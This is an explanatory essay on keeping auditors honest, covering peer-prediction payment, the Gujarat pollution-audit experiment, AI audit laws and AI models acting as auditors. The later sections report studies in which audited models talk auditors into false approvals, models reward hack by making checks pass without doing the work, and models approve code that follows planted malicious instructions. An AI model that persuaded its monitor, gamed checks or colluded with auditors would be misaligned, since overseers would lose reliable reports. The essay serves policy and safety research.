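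When players earned more by making identical claims than by telling the truth, most settled on making the same claim whatever they had received. When other payment rules made identical claims less profitable than honesty, or unstable, players stopped coordinating in that way but still didn't tell the truth. Most people were consistently truthful when their pay did not depend on other players' claims.

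Lehmann points out that manipulation was easy to learn in the game and that telling the truth took no effort. A flat fee would probably work less well in a real audit, which takes effort that the fee doesn't reward. He reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying for unverifiable opinions and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most are also so complicated that the people being paid can't see why honesty would be in their interest.

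### Comparing with someone outside the pact

The audience can subtract the agreement expected by chance so that auditors don't profit from always saying "safe". It pays 1 if the two auditors agree about a system and deducts 1 if their reports on two different systems match. Auditors who always say "safe" earn nothing, because their reports always match and the deduction cancels the payment. In the example, honest auditors agree about the same system 68% of the time and match on different systems about 62% of the time, so they earn about 0.06 on average.

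The auditors can beat this scheme by agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose they say "danger" whenever the developer's name has an even number of letters, which is true of half the systems. They always agree about the same system but match on different systems only half the time, so they earn 0.5, about eight times as much as honest auditors. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove more generally that if people can see something irrelevant and easy to observe as well as what the organiser wants to know, no payment based only on their reports, and designed without knowing how likely each finding is, can guarantee that honesty pays best. They have in mind students who grade each other's essays by length or spelling. AI auditors could also go by a developer's reputation.

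If the audience compares the two auditors' reports with those of an honest independent reviewer, the auditors can no longer profit from relying on the letters in a developer's name. The letters don't help predict what the reviewer will say, so auditors who rely on them earn zero on average. The comparison also improves peer prediction. If the reviewer is as accurate as the auditors, an auditor who always says "safe" earns 0.61 instead of 0.91, slightly less than the 0.63 for honesty.

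The audience still has to score the implied forecast or subtract chance agreement. If it simply pays auditors for agreeing with the reviewer, an auditor who sees signs of danger will again expect the reviewer to agree only 38% of the time and will keep quiet.

A reviewer is expensive, so the audience may want to use one for only some reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare paying auditors for unchecked reports by peer prediction with paying them a fixed amount. Suppose careful work costs an auditor 2, and a careful auditor earns 10 more than a careless one when the reviewer checks. With fixed pay, the reviewer has to check one report in five to make careful work worthwhile. Under peer prediction, if two careless auditors could each earn 2 more than honest ones on unchecked reports, the reviewer would have to check one in three before honest pairs did as well as careless ones.

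They prove that fixed pay needs no more checks than a large group of peer-prediction schemes and gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is then worthwhile whatever the other auditors do. The proof doesn't cover the original scheme of Miller and colleagues, which requires the organiser to know more in advance. The proof also assumes that the reviewer is unbiased, though not always right. An occasional honest second opinion can therefore do more to encourage careful work than constant comparison between auditors who might be working together.

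Experimental evidence on comparing people's answers with those of trusted outsiders is fairly encouraging. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people whose pay did not depend on their answers, and about as accurate as those of people scored against what happened. Lehmann cautions that participants may have assumed the superforecasters were close to the truth. People might behave differently if they thought the outsiders knew no more than they did.

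### A test on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) tests a version of peer prediction on language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model gets a higher score if its answer makes the first model's answer easier to predict. An answer that doesn't help the expert predict earns about zero, so this version doesn't reward models for always saying "safe". Nobody has to know the right answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

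To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using questions from a set of about 37,000. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct opinion worked less well.

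In other tests, judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and depends heavily on an informant. This dependence increases both the help from an honest informant and the harm from a dishonest one, which widens the gap between their scores.

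When an honest and a deceptive version of the same model answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on which models took part. The correlation between a model's scores and its accuracy was about 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Judging whether an AI system is safe is probably more like subjects where informed people disagree than like mathematics, where people who reason correctly reach the same answer.

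The paper's theorems cover a model that deceives on its own, not collusion. In an initial experiment on groups of four models, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive models lower scores than honest ones when only one model deceived, but higher scores when two or three did. An expert with 360 million parameters did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

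## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under audit usually picks the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to rehire them the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### Pressure without a bribe

A developer can get a favourable report by choosing a lenient auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would report a certain flaw with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. An auditor picked at random has a 50% chance of reporting it. If the developer knows the auditors' records and hires the most lenient, the chance falls to 10%.

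A developer that pays only for reports it likes is in effect offering the auditor a bribe. Paying in advance makes this harder, and New York's attorney general secured an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008 that required it. But a fee that doesn't depend on the result can still be too low to cover a proper examination. An auditor who bids that low has to skip some of the work, and the client may not object.

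The hope of repeat business gives the developer influence over the auditor, even if no contract mentions it. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

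Reputation can push auditors towards strictness or leniency. If readers can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones, a reputation for leniency is the most likely to win clients. Liability mostly encourages accurate reports, because an auditor who may have to compensate the victims of a false clean report has a reason to look harder. It has little effect if the auditor has few assets, or if nobody can prove that the auditor should have noticed the problem.

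### Why an auditor with many clients has more to lose

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that large audit firms are harder to influence than small ones. An auditor that already knows a client's systems can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it profits from keeping the client and has a reason to please it. But it earns similar profits from its other clients, and could lose them if someone discovered that it had falsified a report. A firm with more clients therefore has more to lose by falsifying a report for one of them.

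Suppose each client brings the auditor a profit of 1, and one client will leave unless the auditor hides a problem. If the auditor hides it, there is a 20% chance that it will be exposed and lose all its other clients. With five clients, the auditor gains 1 and has an expected loss of 0.8 (20% of 4), so it profits from hiding the problem. The gain and the expected loss are equal at six clients, and with 30 clients the expected loss rises to 5.8 (20% of 29).

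If clients differ in size, whether lying is profitable depends on the share of the auditor's profit that comes from the client it is tempted to please. At a 20% chance of exposure, lying is profitable if that share is more than a sixth. If one of the 30 clients brought in as much as the other 29 together, the auditor would gain 29 by pleasing it and expect to lose only 5.8.

This protection is weak because there are few frontier developers. Suppose there are six, all equally profitable to audit, and a lie has a 20% chance of being exposed. An evaluator that worked for all six would just break even by lying. If two evaluators had three clients each, either could expect to lose only 0.4 of one client's profit, and the chance of exposure would have to reach 50% for honesty to pay as well as lying. Competition between evaluators therefore weakens the incentive to be honest, because each has less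 to lose. Legal liability could make up the difference. At a 20% chance of exposure, damages equal to the profit from three clients would be enough.

Large accounting and consulting firms have many clients outside AI, so by DeAngelo's reasoning they should be more reliable than a specialist because they have more business to lose. Clients left Arthur Andersen in large numbers in 2002 after its failures at Enron. But a bank would drop its accountant over a bad AI audit only if it thought the same fault affected its own accounts. The partner in charge of the AI audit may also depend on the audited developer for most of their income, however many clients the firm has.

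Evidence from financial auditing suggests that dependence on a client's fees does not always make auditors lenient. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite studies finding that auditors report more conservatively on clients that are large relative to their local office. The failure of a large client might do the most damage to the office's reputation, or bring the largest lawsuits. In a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc finds that companies prefer auditors that do better in inspections by the US accounting oversight board. Financial auditors work under public inspection, and investors can sue them. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector yet, so a developer that wants a strict auditor has less information for choosing one.

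DeAngelo's argument fails if exposure doesn't drive clients away. A developer that wants a lenient auditor might be glad to learn which one is lenient. It would lose interest only if regulators or customers stopped accepting that auditor's reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of hiring auditors in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

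The system had safeguards. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

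The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
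- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants. The table therefore compares the two systems over the same period, rather than the same plants before and after a change. The first two rows cover particulates, a form of air pollution, and the last covers all the pollutants.

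| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the repeated readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but high enough not to look suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

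About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

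The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because honest audits mainly reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to expect punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

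### Applying the Gujarat results to AI

Plants in the new system got all of its parts at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeated readings, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Plants could still look for lenient auditors if auditors were not assigned. And if assigned auditors earned only the old market price, they could not afford to do the work.

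Two findings hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced it everywhere in the new system at the same time, so the jump may have had another cause. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their plants. Fear of further checks alone may have changed their behaviour.

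Pollution readings are numbers that can be compared with a legal limit, and two teams using the same methods should get similar results. Some AI safety tests work the same way, such as measuring how often a fixed version of a model complies with dangerous requests. A second team could repeat a fifth of the auditor's tests, and the audience could pay the auditor for accuracy. This is less suitable for an overall judgement that a model is safe, because paying an auditor to match a second team's opinion can discourage the auditor from reporting a real danger.

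A regulator could still assign auditors and pay them centrally for the whole audit, with a bonus for accuracy only on repeatable tests. Auditors might then put too much effort into those tests and too little into looking for unexpected dangers, so the bonus should probably be a small part of the fee.

In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year and audited hundreds of plants. A random draw for a frontier AI audit might have only two or three qualified candidates, all known to the developer. Their staff would also need far longer to learn the developer's systems than an auditor needs to sample a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. They also warn that the people who repeat the readings might begin to collude if a scheme lasted longer than two years.

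### Paying auditors when there is nothing to find

A government that cannot measure an auditor's accuracy needs another way to reward good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this problem with a model of AI companies racing to bring a product to market. Companies can move faster by neglecting safety, but doing so risks a disaster. Auditors first decide whether to invest in good tests, and companies see their auditor's decision before choosing how to behave.

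In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor auditor never does. Good tests cost more than the auditor can recover from its clients, so a good auditor loses 1 while a poor one breaks even. Suppose the government has 1.2 to spend on each company's auditor, and companies behave safely only when their auditor is good. The table shows what the auditor ends up with.

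| How the government pays | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, which must return it after missing an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying every auditor the same amount changes nothing, because a poor auditor is still better off than a good one. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, although it looks more efficient because the government pays only for results. A good auditor's presence makes companies act safely, so the auditor catches nobody and cannot recover its costs. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. call bounties "adversarial incentives" and warn that they prevent a lasting market for good audits from forming.

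They recommend the last scheme in the table, which they call "vigilant incentives". It pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it. In this example, any payment above 1 makes a good auditor better off than a poor one.

Bova et al. then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. With bounties, the simulation nearly always ends up with low-quality auditors and unsafe companies. With vigilant incentives, auditors often invest in good tests when society would want companies to be careful. Some auditors become complacent after companies have behaved well for a while, which lets unsafe behaviour return. The results are much the same with only 10 auditors. With 10 AI companies, which is closer to the frontier market, paying auditors helps less.

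The warning about bounties complicates the advice, drawn from models of bribery, to reward adverse reports so that auditors do not sell their silence. In Bova et al.'s model, auditors fail by not looking rather than by taking bribes, and a reward for adverse reports gives them little reason to look closely at a developer that behaves well whenever someone is watching. Bova et al. warn that ratings which favour auditors for catching unsafe behaviour could have the same effect as a bounty.

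A payment that the auditor may have to return could help with both problems. It would deter a dishonest auditor much as a fine does. The government could also hold the money until it was satisfied, so even an auditor with few assets would have something to lose.

But the government has to find out what auditors missed, and the table assumes that it always does. If it discovers only half of the missed cases, a poor auditor keeps an average of 0.6 from a payment of 1.2, while a good one still makes only 0.2. For the good auditor to earn more, the payment would have to exceed 2, or 10 if the government discovered only one case in ten. Bova et al. also recognise that auditors may not want to enter a business in which missing one problem could ruin them.

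### Five ways to loosen the developer's hold

If a regulator chooses the auditor, the developer can no longer shop for a lenient one or promise it repeat work. But the regulator has to know which auditors are competent, and the developer may lobby over which auditors are eligible. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool of firms that are assigned audits according to their expertise. This is sensible, but if only one firm in the pool has the right expertise, the developer will know in advance which firm will audit it.

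Pooled funding stops the developer from setting the auditor's fee. Developers could pay a levy based on their revenue, and a public body could use it to pay auditors. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked its report could stop contributing. But if developers still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient. Pooled funding therefore works best when someone else chooses the auditor, as in Gujarat.

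Rotation limits how much business an auditor can expect from one client. In DeAngelo's calculation, an auditor in its last year with a client has no future profit from that client to protect. But if three evaluators take turns of a year each, each one returns after two years and so still has future business to protect. Auditors also still benefit from a reputation for leniency if clients choose the next auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the reforms of 2002 did not include it.

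Public auditors don't need fees from the companies they examine. Stein and colleagues compared nine US auditing systems and found that public bodies did more of the work where mistakes could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

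Based on a comparison of who does the auditing in other industries, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision would do most audits of governance and security, and tests based on outputs alone. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff, funded by both the public budget and industry fees. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well auditors in the other industries do their work.

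A public auditor can be independent and still miss something important. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of the US standards agency, which regularly tests face recognition software. The software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, but for years the agency did not measure differences between demographic groups. It did so only after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem. In the model of Bova et al., a government regulator that is as good at detection as private auditors deters more unsafe behaviour than they do, but it also slows more work that society would prefer to go ahead.

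An evaluator can also refuse developers' money. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Such a policy removes the pressure of fees, but the evaluator still benefits from continued access. Its funding then has to come from donors or governments, which may have their own preferences. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work. These cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when a conflict of interest should make an evaluator step aside.

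Having a regulator choose the auditor, pooling the funding and checking the auditor's work make the most convincing combination, because each measure covers a gap the others leave. This combination is also the only one of these options with experimental support, although the evidence comes from pollution audits. Evaluators can refuse payment on their own, but the other changes mostly need legislation or an agreement between developers.

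### The rules in late 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its new act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026), so the law will probably cover only a few companies.

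The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill shortly before it became law, says that the fee cannot depend on the result and that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer. These rules forbid the most obvious bribes, but they do not stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the following year. In that respect, the Illinois system resembles Gujarat's before the experiment.

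The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the act, including its requirements for a published safety framework, and assessing the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions.

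The state will find it hard to check the auditor's work. According to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft, the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. But DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so investigators might still obtain it after an accident. Illinois could make the audits much stronger by letting an agency assign auditors from an approved list and repeat some of their tests. This need not cost much, because there are so few companies to cover.

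Laws in California and New York require less. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but don't have to be audited. The developer decides whether to bring in an auditor, and neither law's disclosure rule makes anyone else responsible for choosing or paying one.

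Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw approval from those that did the job badly. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate and from whom, and would presumably have paid for it. AB 1405 would not have changed who chooses or pays auditors, but would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency that would also take complaints about them. In July 2026, DLA Piper still described the Illinois act as the only US AI law that required a third-party audit. It also cited a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as a sign of interest in audits elsewhere.

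The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, whom they choose and pay themselves. But the European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. None of the US rules described here clearly gives an independent reviewer a legal right to examine a model. How much the Commission's power deters false reports depends on how often the Commission uses it.

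President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Without legal powers, the overseer could criticise a weak audit but could not make a company replace the auditor or hand over the evidence.

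## AI models as auditors

An AI model that audits another isn't paid for the work and has no future contract to protect. It can also read far more than a person can, which is why the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents for much of their analysis. But a model's conclusions depend on how its developers trained and rewarded it, and on what it reads during the audit. The company that runs the auditing model can still lose fees and access, so the people who choose the model and write its instructions have the usual motives for collusion.

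Punishing a model for a false report is also difficult. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes AI counterparts to the penalties that deter human cartels. Designers can lower a model's score during training when it colludes, take away its tools, or exclude it from later work. In one simulation the paper describes, a large enough training penalty almost eliminated collusion between pricing programs. Penalties after release are weaker, because a company can alter 1% of a model's parameters and redeploy it as a new model with a clean record. DeAngelo's argument that auditors protect their future business therefore applies to the company behind the model, and any penalty for a false report has to fall on that company.

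### When the audited model can reply

In 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* described an experiment on whether an AI model can persuade its auditor to drop an objection. In each of 150 cases, one model had to justify a decision under a written policy and another audited it. The decisions concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents in which developers describe a model's performance and limits). The evidence only partly met the policy in every case, so the auditor should not have approved any of the decisions.

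The audited model submitted its decision and evidence, and the auditor recorded a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the audited model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained new evidence that the policy allowed. If it did not, and the auditor still moved from an objection to approval, with or without caveats, the case counted as false compliance caused by persuasion.

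In one example, a model passed its overall performance threshold but did worse for small-business customers. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved plan to deal with it. The auditor objected at first. The audited model conceded that its evidence was incomplete, then suggested certifying the model anyway, with the weakness disclosed and more tests to follow.

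The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the audited model could not reply, but persuasion led to false approval in 12% of cases when it could. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced that rate to 4%. The reminder cut the overall false approval rate from about 11% to about 5%. The remaining failures all involved model cards and were especially common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could see the auditor's full reasoning. The audited model could then aim its reply at the question the auditor had left open.

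This was a small experiment, published only on a blog. If auditors who got no reply had a true failure rate of 12%, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases would be only about 4%, so the replies probably did cause some false approvals. The benefit of the reminder is less certain. If half of the other 125 cases included it, that half had about five fewer failures than the rest, which could be luck.

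Because every case deserved an objection, the experiment could not show how often a reply rightly corrects a mistaken auditor. Banning replies would also prevent those corrections. Strange Loop Canon considers a rule for auditors that object because a requirement lacks support. Such an auditor could later approve only if new evidence met the requirement, or if the auditor withdrew the requirement and explained why. The post concedes that the rule is very strict, since a better argument from the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

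A milder rule would send a case to an independent reviewer whenever the auditor changed its verdict without new evidence. This rule is easier to apply to AI auditors than to human ones, because the system can store the first verdict before the reply arrives.

Another model's reasoning can mislead an AI auditor even when nobody is trying to persuade the auditor. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular answer. With this hint, Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% of the questions right when it answered alone, but only 40% when it first read Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning and answer. An auditor should probably form its own view of the evidence before it reads the developer's explanation.

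### The same audit with different materials

An auditor's findings can also depend on the background material it receives. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) using Petri, a tool in which one model audits another. The auditor invents a situation, such as a programming job, and plays both the user and the computer system to try to provoke a particular fault. In this study, three other models then scored the conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more of the fault.

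Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They planned 20 audits for each combination of auditor, audited model, fault and materials. One group of auditors got no extra materials. A second group got the code of a real software project, because earlier work had found that this makes audits more realistic. A third group got transcripts of the audited model taking a published test for a similar fault, and the abstract of the paper that introduced the test. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking, which here means making a project's checks pass without doing the work.

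| Auditor and audited model | Nothing extra | Project code | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The project code lowered scores in both pairs where they had much room to fall. The transcripts raised scores in all four pairs, but most of the rise remained when the auditor got only the abstract, which may simply have given it ideas for tempting a model to cheat. When Slater and colleagues switched to another study's description of reward hacking and its larger collection of code, the code still lowered scores in three pairs, but the transcripts no longer made a difference. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on two other faults, helping with harmful requests and endorsing a user's defective code.

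GPT-5.6 Sol could complete the audits about harmful requests only when it had the project code. Without the code, its developer's safeguards flagged the audits as a possible cybersecurity risk. A company that makes an auditing model can therefore limit what the model can examine, even unintentionally.

None of these scores measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use, because the auditor is trying to make it cheat. A low score may mean that the model is well behaved or that the auditor didn't find what would make it cheat. A developer could therefore get a better report by changing the audit's setup, without anyone making a false statement. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, adding the project code cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A developer could say the code was added to make the audit more realistic, and the judging models did rate the audits with the code as more realistic.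 Nothing in the study suggests that any developer has done this.

Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditing models before relying on the results. Auditors could also publish their materials and settings so an independent reviewer could repeat the audit with different ones. Repeating an automated audit takes mostly computing power, so a reviewer could check far more automated audits than human ones.

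### When a harsher penalty weakens the auditor

When a developer trains an auditor together with the model it checks, the rewards for each affect the other. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. A reward is a training signal that makes a behaviour more common, so neither model has to want anything.

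Suppose the solver gains 2 from a persuasive wrong answer but loses 10 if the auditor checks it. The auditor loses 1 for every check, plus another 2 if the answer is right, but gains 10 if the answer is wrong. If the auditor checks 20% of answers, the solver's expected loss from a wrong answer is 2, the same as its gain. If 25% of answers are wrong, the auditor's expected gain from a check is 2.5, which equals the 1 it loses by checking plus an expected loss of 1.5 from false alarms. At these rates, neither can do better by changing its behaviour.

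If the solver's penalty rises from 10 to 20, wrong answers are no longer worthwhile and become rarer. Checks then rarely find errors, so the auditor makes fewer of them. Once it checks only 10% of answers, half the earlier rate, the solver gains as much from wrong answers as it did before the penalty rose. Checking is worthwhile for the auditor only when at least 25% of answers are wrong, so the error rate settles at 25%, the same as before.

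In general, the balance is at

share of right answers = (C − c) / (C + e)

share of answers checked = g / D,

where C is the auditor's reward for catching a wrong answer, c is the cost of a check, e is the auditor's loss from a false alarm, g is the solver's gain from a wrong answer and D is what the solver loses if caught. The solver's penalty D appears only in the second formula. To make wrong answers rarer, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising C from 10 to 22 reduces the share of wrong answers from 25% to 12.5%.

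This result is known as the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people that partly support it. Inspectors did inspect less when punishments were heavier, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

Models in training may never settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards. A controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, including some that reward the auditor more for catching errors and others that encourage the solver to decline difficult questions. After each round of training, the controller scores the results on separate problems, where correct answers raise the score most and undetected errors lower it most. It then tends to choose reward sets that have recently worked well.

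The scheme was tested on two copies of a programming model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Under two schemes with fixed rewards, that share ended at about 60%. In one of the fixed schemes, the auditor had less reason to look for bugs as the solver improved, and partway through training it declined to write a test 99.7% of the time.

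Much of the improvement under changing rewards came from the solver learning when to decline. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it would have declined, it failed 86% of them. The auditor caught fewer bugs than before, so the experiment is weak evidence that the scheme keeps an auditor watchful. The experiment also included only one training run per scheme. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver declined so often that it scored lower overall than the original model, even though it made far fewer errors.

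The controller also needs an outside signal that shows which answers were right. Here the researchers could run each program against known tests, but no such test exists for a judgement that an AI system is safe. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose an outside judge, perhaps a person, who reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model can tell in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see. The auditor loses reward for errors it missed, so it now risks a penalty if it flags nothing.

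The judge does the job of an independent reviewer, and how often it checks answers matters just as much as it does for that reviewer. Suppose the auditor flags nothing, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers it checks and 10% of the right ones. If it checks one answer in 20, the solver's penalty for a rejected answer must exceed 57 to outweigh a gain of 2 from answering wrongly. If it checks one in five, a penalty of 15 is enough.

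### Auditors that share an origin with the audited model

A company that uses one of its models to audit another controls both sides of the audit. It could train the auditor to overlook certain faults, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Even if it doesn't, models with similar training may make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

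Suppose an auditor and a reviewer each miss 30% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same flaw only 9% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 30% of the time, and the reviewer catches nothing the auditor missed. The reviewer could still expose an auditor that found a flaw and hid it, since the reviewer would find the flaw too, but not if their shared training leads both of them to stay silent.

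An auditor with the same weights as the audited model is in effect checking its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) studied this with ten models on tasks such as writing code and handling confidential email. It compared a model's rating of an action it had just taken with its rating of the same action presented by a user in a new conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it themselves. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in its source files.

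Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action and the action appeared earlier in the conversation as its own work. Developers who test an auditor only on a fixed set of examples from other sources may therefore overestimate its reliability. Starting a new conversation for the audit is an easy remedy for this bias, but it does not address shared blind spots.

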